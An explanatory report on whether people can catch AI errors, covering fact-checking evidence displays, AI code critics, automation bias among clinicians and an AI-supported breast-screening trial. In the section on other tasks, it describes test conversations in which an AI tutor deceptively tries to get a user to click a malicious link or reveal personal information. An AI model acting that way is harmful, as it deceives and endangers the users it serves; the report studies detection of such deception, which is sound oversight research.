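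Fok and Weld also list 29 earlier comparisons of people working with AI explanations. By their classification, five of the explanations allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it happened even without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results had been published. One of the five is the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, where much of the gain may have come from people supplying answers they already knew.

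The DeepMind result has a similar weakness. The AI's quotations may have been sound even when its verdict was wrong, and Jain and colleagues didn't score them separately. The experiment therefore shows that these quotations did no clear harm, but not that people can resist misleading ones.

People also have to read the evidence for it to be useful. In earlier research, they opened links to an AI's sources only 22% to 28% of the time. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested putting the evidence one click away on the same screen. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims with an AI verdict, a confidence score and two source passages, and decided whether to use the verdict or call for more research. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis summarising the experiment, 64% of participants opened both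 passages for every claim and three people opened none. But people used the evidence less when they also had a written explanation, and those who trusted the AI more tended to rely on the explanation.

The order in which people see the AI's answer and the evidence may matter too. Recchia and colleagues had people read GPT-4's answer before researching a question online, and their confidence in its wrong answers grew as they researched. DeepMind's evidence group never saw a verdict, so they had no answer to try to confirm. The two experiments differed in many other ways, but within DeepMind's comparison, only groups that saw the AI's verdict did clearly worse on its errors. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who first read an argument for each of two options did better on questions that the model got wrong, though not overall.

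### What changed when raters improved

To combine evidence with majority voting, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations. The majority answer was right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%. But people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so these raters had more practice than the unassisted raters who produced the 89.3% figure.

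In a later wave, unassisted raters from the same pool individually scored 82.7% on the whole set, up from 75.1%, and practice may explain the gain. The table shows accuracy on all 1,918 sentences when a majority of each group decided the doubtful ones.

| Who decided the 280 doubtful sentences | Accuracy on the whole set |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| Unassisted raters, first wave | 89.3% |
| Raters with evidence, more practised | 91.3% |
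| Unassisted raters, later wave | 90.3% |
| Raters with evidence, later wave | 90.5% |
| Raters with the full output, later wave | 88.9% |

Unassisted raters in the later wave achieved half of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%, even though the researchers had fewer ratings per sentence to combine. Giving these raters evidence made no clear difference. The comparison of ten groups makes a stronger case for giving raters evidence, since those who had it beat unassisted raters from the same period by six points.

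The full output with its confidence score now lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A practised rater probably finds most of the useful pages without help, so the AI's quotations add little, while its wrong verdicts can still mislead. An organisation that tests its tools on new staff could therefore choose a display that makes the same people less accurate a few months later.

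### The same approach on other tasks

The fact-checking result depended on people being better than the AI where the AI was unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested whether this is true for a wider range of tasks. It used 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, long texts, logic puzzles and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The researchers compared GPT-5-mini with 420 people recruited online. They dropped one source on which the AI was almost always right. They then used part of the remaining questions to set the routing rules and tested those rules on the other 952.

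The AI scored 68.9% and the human majority 49.9%. The best rules for choosing between their answers scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, or about four questions. A gain that small could easily be chance. Even a perfect rule could have added only 8.9 points, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions.

Low confidence mostly identified questions that were hard for everyone. The researchers selected the questions from each source on which the AI was least confident and tested help on 122 of them. Individual people answered 28.4% correctly and the AI 37.7%, whereas people had done better than the AI on DeepMind's doubtful sentences. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so rescaling the confidence scores cannot make them useful for finding errors.

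Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, made them more accurate but not clearly better at catching the AI's errors. Their accuracy on the 122 questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own score. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. When the AI's answer was wrong, people still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time.

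The other form split each question into smaller ones and asked people only about the ones the AI was unsure about. This worked when the parts were separate facts that people could look up. On 20 questions that required web searches, the majority answer was right 11 times, compared with nine without help and six for the AI alone. On 12 graduate-level science questions, the number of right answers fell from six to one.

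On the 17 deception questions, the human majority was right on nine without help and on none with the smaller questions. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The AI that wrote the smaller questions asked ten about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a person could have answered them all correctly without learning about the deception.

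People and the AI made different kinds of errors on some tasks. In conversations like the one about gardening, people noticed attempts to extract personal information, such as a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links. A router could in principle use such differences instead of confidence. But these patterns are based on few questions, and routing by them didn't help when Shi and colleagues tried it on other tasks.

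### Critics that point to an error

An AI can also help by criticising an answer instead of giving one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained an OpenAI model called CriticGPT to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. For much of the training data, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them. The programmers then rated the model's criticisms, and because they knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether the model had found them.

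One piece of code was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", which it enforced by checking whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a file in a folder with a similar name could pass the check. A programmer can test this in a minute with a folder called "/safedir2", without trusting CriticGPT.

The critic caught more of the inserted bugs than programmers whom OpenAI paid to review code, even though the programmers typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. For errors that ChatGPT made on its own, raters preferred the critic's comments to human ones 63% of the time. But the critic also invented more bugs than people did. When programmers started from the critic's comments, their reviews were about as thorough as the critic's alone and contained fewer invented bugs. They often deleted comments but seldom added new ones, so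 they helped mainly by rejecting false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, people who read its criticism lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second reviewers who saw no criticism gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers they checked. This comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had flagged a problem.

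OpenAI built its next code reviewer for everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that CriticGPT was not suitable for this. The new reviewer can read a whole codebase and run code, which helped it find more serious problems with fewer false alarms. By October 2025, it was checking more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. A change doesn't prove that the comment was right, but the programmers could test the comment before acting on it.

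Trębacz and colleagues accept that the reviewer will miss some bugs, because programmers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. They want it to make a comment only when this sum is positive:

value of a comment = chance it is right × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment has a 60% chance of being right, takes ten minutes to check and wastes another 20 if it is wrong. If a correct comment would save five hours of repairs, its expected value is 180 − 10 − 8 = 162 minutes. If it would only fix a typo and save five minutes, the value is 3 − 10 − 8 = −15 minutes, and the reviewer should leave it out. A warning about one Chinese word is much harder for the emergency physician to check, because it requires finding someone who reads Chinese.

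A reported bug gives the programmer a specific claim to check, but a review with no comments leaves nothing to test, and it could mean either that the code is sound or that the reviewer missed a problem. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. The risk is greater when the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, as in their system, because it may miss its own errors. Programmers made changes after 46% of the comments on code written entirely by the AI, compared with 53% of those on human code. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on the AI's own code, but these rates cover only the problems it reported.

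### Which tasks suit this kind of help

Psychologists have studied when a group member with the right answer can convince the others. Fok and Weld apply four conditions from that research to AI. The members must share a language or a set of mathematical rules and have enough information to solve the problem. Those who can't solve it must know enough to recognise a correct solution. The member with the answer must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

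The strawberry example meets these conditions because anyone who can read the two quotations can compare the amounts. The "/safedir" bug also meets them if the reader is a programmer. The seizure sentence fails the first condition because the physician doesn't know the language of the output. Backtranslation gets around this only if the physician trusts a second translation.

Checking also has to take less effort than doing the task again. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, AI suggestions helped when they directed people to the relevant part of a long story, which they could reread. Suggestions did harm on tedious problems, such as long chains of nested true-or-false statements. A careful person could have solved these alone, but checking the suggestion took as much work as solving the problem, and people tended to accept it. Suggestions also misled people about which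 cartoon caption was funniest, where there was no fact to look up.

Even an easy and reliable check adds little if the person knows nothing that the AI has missed. DeepMind's raters could improve on the AI because they could judge web pages about ordinary facts and did better than the AI on sentences where its confidence was low. Most people in the May 2026 study could not have judged a chemistry synthesis, no matter how clearly the screen showed it. For questions like that, the researchers suggest recruiting experts.

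## What happens when clinicians receive wrong advice from software?

Experts are better able than people recruited online to catch an AI system's errors, but they also follow wrong advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram appeared beside a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

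*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers who ran the study had made up the suggestions, so the results show how radiologists respond to errors but not how often a real product would make them.

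### From the cockpit to the clinic

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough to catch its errors. Psychologists developed the idea in aviation research in the 1990s. They distinguished two kinds of error, and *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, still uses their definition. An *error of commission* is acting on wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. A pilot who doesn't notice a falling fuel level because no alarm has sounded makes an *error of omission*.

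Aviation Today (2000) describes an experiment in which 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. People with only the flight instruments responded much more reliably than those who also had the aid. *Automation*, a study from the same line of research, compared people with and without an aid on the same events and concluded that having the aid caused the errors of omission. But people with the aid did slightly better on the events it handled correctly.

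Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems the automation missed (errors of omission) and to follow it when it was wrong (errors of commission). Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants used software that warns of prescribing mistakes. Correct warnings greatly reduced the number of mistakes, but participants overlooked mistakes when the software gave no warning and acted on warnings that were wrong. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm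 drugs and blood thinners.

### Why people stop checking

Clinicians may follow wrong advice because accepting the software's answer saves effort. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, time pressure moved people's judgements further towards the AI's. But in the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks increased automation bias. The effort of checking may still matter a great deal when outputs are hard to verify. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to software as its output becomes harder to confirm independently.

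People also learn to trust software that has usually been right. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. This trust is partly reasonable, because nobody has time to recheck every result from a system that is nearly always right.

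The same article suggests that clinicians may also transfer responsibility for the decision to the machine, an effect reportedly strongest when the machine's advice is that a case is normal. Two-person flight crews may have done no better than one person because each member left the checking to the other or to the automation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to depend on accountability, as well as on the task and the interface.

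These explanations are hard to separate in practice. A tired radiologist who accepts a "normal" result from reliable software is simultaneously saving effort, relying on the software's record and perhaps feeling less responsible.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

Training should reduce automation bias if the bias comes from not knowing that AI makes mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan that ran from June to August 2025. All the physicians had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

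Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written case descriptions. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional medical resources. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Under the scoring plan in Akhtar and colleagues' registration of the trial, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians listed three possible diagnoses for each case, with findings for and against each. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis earned one point, while most other answers earned one point if partly right and two if fully right. Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant belonged to scored the answers.

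| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the whole difference came from those, physicians lost about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the rest lost nothing, those who consulted it would have lost about 40 points on each case with an error.

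The trial can't show how much of this loss was harm, because no group worked without AI. Error-free advice may have raised scores above what physicians would have achieved alone, in which case some of the 14 points reflect help that the other group didn't get. In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below an unaided baseline, so some harm is likely in Qazi's trial too.

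A follow-up trial tested a remedy with 72 physicians, again using six vignettes, three with planted errors. The remedy combines a reminder of how accurate the model generally is with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The reminder alone doesn't show physicians which recommendations are wrong, so the remedy depends on the signals being low for those cases and on physicians acting on them. Either condition can fail, since some models are equally confident whether they are right or wrong, and DeepMind's raters followed wrong verdicts even when they could see that the AI's confidence was low.

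### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the effect in Qazi's trial looks like the known influence of wrong information from any source. A senior colleague who suggested the same wrong diagnosis might mislead a physician just as badly. If so, the trial shows that wrong advice can sway physicians, but not that they defer to machines in particular.

To separate the two explanations, a trial would need another group that received the same wrong recommendations, labelled as coming from a human expert. If both groups did equally badly, the source wouldn't matter. If physicians did worse with the AI label, some of the harm would come from attributing the advice to AI. A group with no advice would also show how much harm each source does.

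In an earlier experiment, *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. Each participant received accurate advice on six cases and inaccurate advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from an AI system and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

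Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy, and labelling the advice as coming from an AI system made no clear difference. Of the internal and emergency physicians, 42% gave the wrong diagnosis every time they received wrong advice, as did 28% of the radiologists. Radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI system, but this didn't stop them from following it. Physicians' opinions of AI may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

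These results support the objection for errors of commission. They don't settle it for modern language models, since Gaube and colleagues used short written advice, and a fluent model that answers questions might be more persuasive. With two wrong cases per physician, the experiment could also have missed a small difference between the labels. The results don't extend to errors of omission, because the aviation research traced those to the presence of the aid itself.

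The source of wrong advice matters for preventing misdiagnoses, even though the harm to the patient is the same. If physicians are susceptible to suggestions from anyone, warning them about AI in particular may do little. Having them record their own diagnosis before they see any advice would be more promising, since it would protect against mistakes by both colleagues and software.

### Explanations that persuade

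AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an early test of explanations, in which Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians in 13 US states nine vignettes of patients in hospital with acute breathing problems. Some clinicians received advice from a deliberately biased AI model. The bias lowered their accuracy, and explanations drawn on the images didn't remove the effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). Regulators and researchers have often hoped that explanations would help clinicians recognise wrong advice.

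Written explanations might work better, since a physician can follow an argument more easily than a highlighted patch on an X-ray. In 2026, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared three formats of AI advice in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to one of these formats or to no AI help. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The advice came from GPT-4, and the researchers left its errors in.

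| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | How often they gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked and explained | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

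The ranked list did worst, although it resembles the way physicians learn to reason. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other diagnoses. The list also had more wrong first answers than the other formats, though the right diagnosis was sometimes further down.

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. The last column of the table gives little support for this, because radiologists who saw almost no explanation repeated wrong diagnoses about as rarely. Errors in the reasoning also didn't make radiologists less likely to agree with a correct diagnosis. They agreed 94% of the time when the reasoning contained an error and 91% when it didn't. Someone using the reasoning to check the diagnosis should have agreed less often when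 the reasoning was wrong.

Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when asked to reason step by step. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnoses and explanations were correct, but it had no significant effect on the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. The study also used only 20 cases, so each figure for wrong diagnoses depends on a handful of them.

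### When a citation seems to support the error

Cited sources should help physicians check an answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

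Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA was right on 93% of questions where most physicians found at least one supporting source among its citations, and on 66% of the others, so it was sensible for physicians to trust supported answers more than unsupported ones.

That sensible habit failed when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and CORA had a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported it.

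These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign supporting citations at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support for CORA's. Still, the result qualifies Google DeepMind's more encouraging one, in which raters saw quotations without a verdict. CORA's physicians saw the answer first, which may have made it easier to read support into the sources.

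### Physicians and lay people

The largest of these experiments appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. An earlier version, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes two studies in which people diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. In one, 623 members of the public decided whether each of 12 moles was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw highlighted areas, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

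AI help raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The written explanations had the largest effect, whether the AI was right or wrong. When it was right, they raised accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6 for the prediction alone.

The explanations therefore helped people on average only because the AI was usually right. If the gain when it was right and the loss when it was wrong each stayed the same size, the explanations would help on average as long as the AI was right more than about 61% of the time.

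The misleading explanations rarely described features that weren't there. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that one half didn't match the other. Lay people could confirm this from the photograph, but they didn't know that harmless moles can also be irregular, so they took the mismatch as much stronger evidence of melanoma than it was.

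In the other study, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of looking at photographs of 34 possible conditions and typing in their three most likely diagnoses. AI help raised the accuracy of their first choice by about 21 points, and wrong predictions barely lowered it, whatever explanation came with them. Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion (quoted in Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*).

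Some physicians may be resilient to wrong advice, but the results are weak evidence that they are. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could hardly make them less accurate. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would show no drop in accuracy, just like one who recognized the AI's error.

The physicians also left much of the correct advice unused. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but the physicians' first choice was right only about 33% of the time with its help. People who are reluctant to take any advice will also resist wrong advice, even when they can't tell that it's wrong.

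Xu and colleagues compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task and found that a larger share of the students were *deferential*, meaning they were right only when the AI was right. But someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of missing both of two cases that the AI got wrong, and so could count as deferential. The students' rate may have been higher partly because they knew less dermatology. Tasks that experts can usually do provide better evidence that expertise helps. In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists were misled less often than beginners, and *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, also found experts less susceptible to wrong advice.

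### Could the clinician have caught the error?

The dermatology results show why it matters whether a clinician could have made the right diagnosis alone. A radiologist who would have read a mammogram correctly, but changes the reading because of a wrong suggestion, clearly shows automation bias, because she had the knowledge to catch the error. A primary care physician who accepts a wrong answer from the AI about a rare skin lymphoma she has never seen may have had no basis for doubting it, so her error is not clearly automation bias.

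Most trials study people like the radiologist because researchers need cases with known answers and recruit clinicians trained in such cases. They also need clinicians who are right fairly often without the software, because otherwise wrong advice can't lower accuracy enough to measure. If nobody in a trial could recognise the planted errors, researchers would measure little effect even if everyone followed the wrong advice.

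The published counts from Chanda and colleagues' data imply that the physician's first answer and that of the AI, CORA, were both wrong on 44 occasions. None of those 44 ended with a right answer, so CORA and its sources never led a physician to an answer that both had missed. All 110 mistakes that physicians corrected were on questions that CORA had answered correctly.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and physicians must decide how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers chose six hard cases and had five experts rate every possible treatment beforehand. Without AI, the 228 critical care physicians in the experiment chose an optimal treatment only 47% of the time.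 The researchers' AI system did better than clinicians across thousands of past patients, but its single recommendation was optimal for only about 32% of the decisions in this experiment.

Physicians who saw that recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56% of the time. This was far better than following the AI every time, though the gain over physicians without AI could have been due to chance. The rate was 48% for physicians who instead saw two or three options to consider, and 43% for those who saw a list of treatments to avoid, so leaving more of the choice to the physician didn't help.

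Seeing a recommendation made the physicians more likely to choose it, by about as much when it was poor as when it was good, so they weren't simply good at spotting bad recommendations. But when it was poor, they also seemed more likely to choose a similar treatment, such as the same drug dose with a little less fluid, and these similar treatments were optimal much more often than less similar ones. Sivaraman and colleagues think the recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the patient, although only seven participants wrote that it had.

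This kind of improvement requires a physician who knows the subject and a wrong answer that is close to a right one. Critical care physicians understand what fluids and blood-pressure drugs do, so they can adjust a dose that seems too high. An emergency physician who can't read Chinese can't improve a Chinese sentence by changing one character. Even in the sepsis experiment, "optimal" meant what five experts agreed on, because nobody could observe what would have happened to the patients under each treatment.

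The trials therefore support only a limited conclusion about outputs that neither the human nor the AI can check. If trained physicians with time and reference books miss errors they could have caught, people without the necessary knowledge are unlikely to catch more. The trials can't show how often such outputs are wrong, because the researchers chose how many errors to include. They also can't show that accepting one was unreasonable. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time would do better always following an AI that is right 79% of the time than trusting their own judgement, even though about one in five of the AI's answers would be wrong.

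The usual remedies also depend on what the clinician already knows. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer helps only if the clinician can form a useful one, and more time helps only if they know what to look for. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, more physicians deferred to the AI when they saw its answer and a written explanation before making their own diagnosis, so the order may matter for people with some relevant knowledge. But the emergency physician, who doesn't know Chinese, can't write their own translation before seeing the AI's.

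## Can a tested record replace understanding of the single case?

A physician who can't check an AI system's diagnosis may still have a good reason to follow it, if tests have shown that the system is usually right about similar patients. People trust thermometers for the same kind of reason, without knowing how they work. A good record may justify acting on a particular diagnosis or temperature reading, though it doesn't verify that the diagnosis or reading is correct.

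Philosophers call this view *reliabilism*. In the version that Alvin Goldman published in 1986, a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Juan Durán extend the idea to pairs in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. They treat the person and the AI as a single process and define when an outsider may accept its output:

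A third party, such as a patient or a regulator, is justified in believing that the output of a person working with an AI is adequate for a task if and only if the interaction that produced it is reliable for that task.

An interaction is reliable if it usually gives adequate results across the kinds of cases people use it for. In prediction tasks, "adequate" mainly means accurate. Reliability is a property of the whole process (the task, the AI system and the rules for consulting it), not of any single use. A reliable process will therefore sometimes give a wrong answer that people were justified in accepting.

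A process can be reliable without anyone knowing it, but someone deciding whether to use it needs evidence that it is. Ferrario and colleagues look at how well the human and AI have performed together, whether their method meets the standards of the field, and whether the institution trains users, monitors errors and tracks software updates. Complementarity, meaning that the pair performs better than either the human or the AI alone, is one piece of evidence about performance.

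A pair can be reliable without doing better than both of its members. If an AI never made a mistake, a person who always followed it would always be right, but the pair could not do better than the AI alone. A pair can also show complementarity, meaning that it does better than both members, and still be unreliable. Two members who are each right 30% of the time might be right 40% of the time together, which would leave most of their answers wrong.

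In one of the paper's examples, a student named Lloyd needs homework answers that his classmate Jack worked out with a language model. The model often makes mistakes, but Jack has a history of catching them by testing its steps and comparing them with his textbook. Lloyd therefore has some reason to accept the answers, even though he hasn't checked them himself.

Jack's record is good because he can check the model's work, but the emergency physician can't check a Chinese translation. When neither the human nor the AI can check the output, evidence that the pair is reliable has to come from outside the pair.

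### A trial of AI in breast screening

The strongest example is a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, reported in full in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. A radiologist can see a suspicious lump on a mammogram, but nobody can confirm from the image alone that a woman has no cancer. The trial compared the programme's usual practice, in which two radiologists read each examination, with a method that used AI.

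In the method Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a commercial program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher, but radiologists saw the marks only after a first look without them. The radiologists decided which women to recall for further tests.

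The radiologists knew the risk score from the start, and the researchers wanted it to influence them. The researchers expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers when the score was high and raise fewer false alarms when it was low. The scores separated the women well. In an interim analysis, radiologists found 208 cancers among the 2,875 women with a score of 10, or about one in 14. They found six among the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7.

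| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer who got the all-clear | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI-supported screening detected a larger share of cancers, and about 1.5% of healthy women in both groups had false alarms. The AI-supported group also had 12% fewer *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. This difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. In the interim analysis, the AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings.

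The trial could measure all this because it checked the judgments of the radiologists and the AI against outside evidence. When radiologists recalled a woman, a biopsy or surgery showed whether she had cancer. For the other women, the researchers waited up to two years to see who was diagnosed. Without the biopsies and surgery, they couldn't have told false alarms from real cancers, and without the follow-up, they would have counted missed cancers as correct all-clears.

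A biopsy doesn't show whether a cancer would ever have harmed the woman. The interim analysis found 60 *in situ* cancers (which haven't spread into surrounding tissue) with AI and 38 without. Some in situ cancers never cause harm. The extra ones probably don't explain the higher detection rate, because in the full results the improvement held for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, also notes that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes.

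A woman with an all-clear needs to know how often screening like hers misses something. In the trial's AI-supported group, about one woman in 650 had an interval cancer. The trial didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show complementarity, but she doesn't need to know whether the AI would have done better without the radiologist.

### When a record applies to a new case

A record is a good reason to rely on a new output only if four conditions hold. People must eventually find out which outputs were right, the new case must be like the tested ones, the system must not have changed since the test, and the outputs must not have been selected to pass it. The Swedish trial comes close to meeting all four conditions, but translation and clinical advice often don't.

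Hospitals don't routinely find out whether their translated instructions were right. If a patient with epilepsy returns after another seizure, the staff may assume that the patient forgot to take the drugs. A hospital could create a record by having bilingual clinicians check a random sample of pages every month, at least in languages for which it can find them. Whether clinical advice can be checked afterwards depends on the question. A biopsy can settle whether a mole was a melanoma, but a patient with a minor infection may recover whether or not the diagnosis was right. For treatment decisions, as in the sepsis experiment, nobody sees what the other treatment would have done.

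It is also hard to say which cases are similar enough to the tested ones. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), points out that the Swedish trial covered one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. A different way of using AI is also a different process, with its own record. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* puts the increase in cancers detected at 29% in the Swedish trial, about 14% in a Korean study where AI assisted a single radiologist, and 4% where AI replaced one of two radiologists. The reviewers calculate an average of 13% but advise against using it, because the studies addressed different questions.

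A physician judging a translation can choose from several records. In the 2019 study of Google Translate, 8% of all Chinese translations were potentially harmful, compared with 16% of those about medication. The seizure sentence belongs to both groups. It also belongs to the much smaller group of sentences that use "bridge" in its medical sense, for which nobody has a record. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. The same output can count as the product of a broad process or a narrow one, and the two can differ in reliability. A sensible choice is the narrowest group that the physician can recognise from the English and that has enough tested cases, so here 16% is a better guide than 8%.

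According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the strongest evidence that AI helps with perceptual tasks comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, where the software looks for the same kind of abnormality each time. Language models that give clinical advice are harder to assess by their test record, because physicians can ask them anything.

Software updates can make a record out of date. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran the version from the Swedish trial and a newer one on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%. But among 200 interval cancers, 24 lost the highest score and 23 gained it. Under the Swedish trial's rules, one radiologist instead of two would read an examination that lost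 the highest score. The newer version also gave the highest score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, and its effect on future recalls is unknown.

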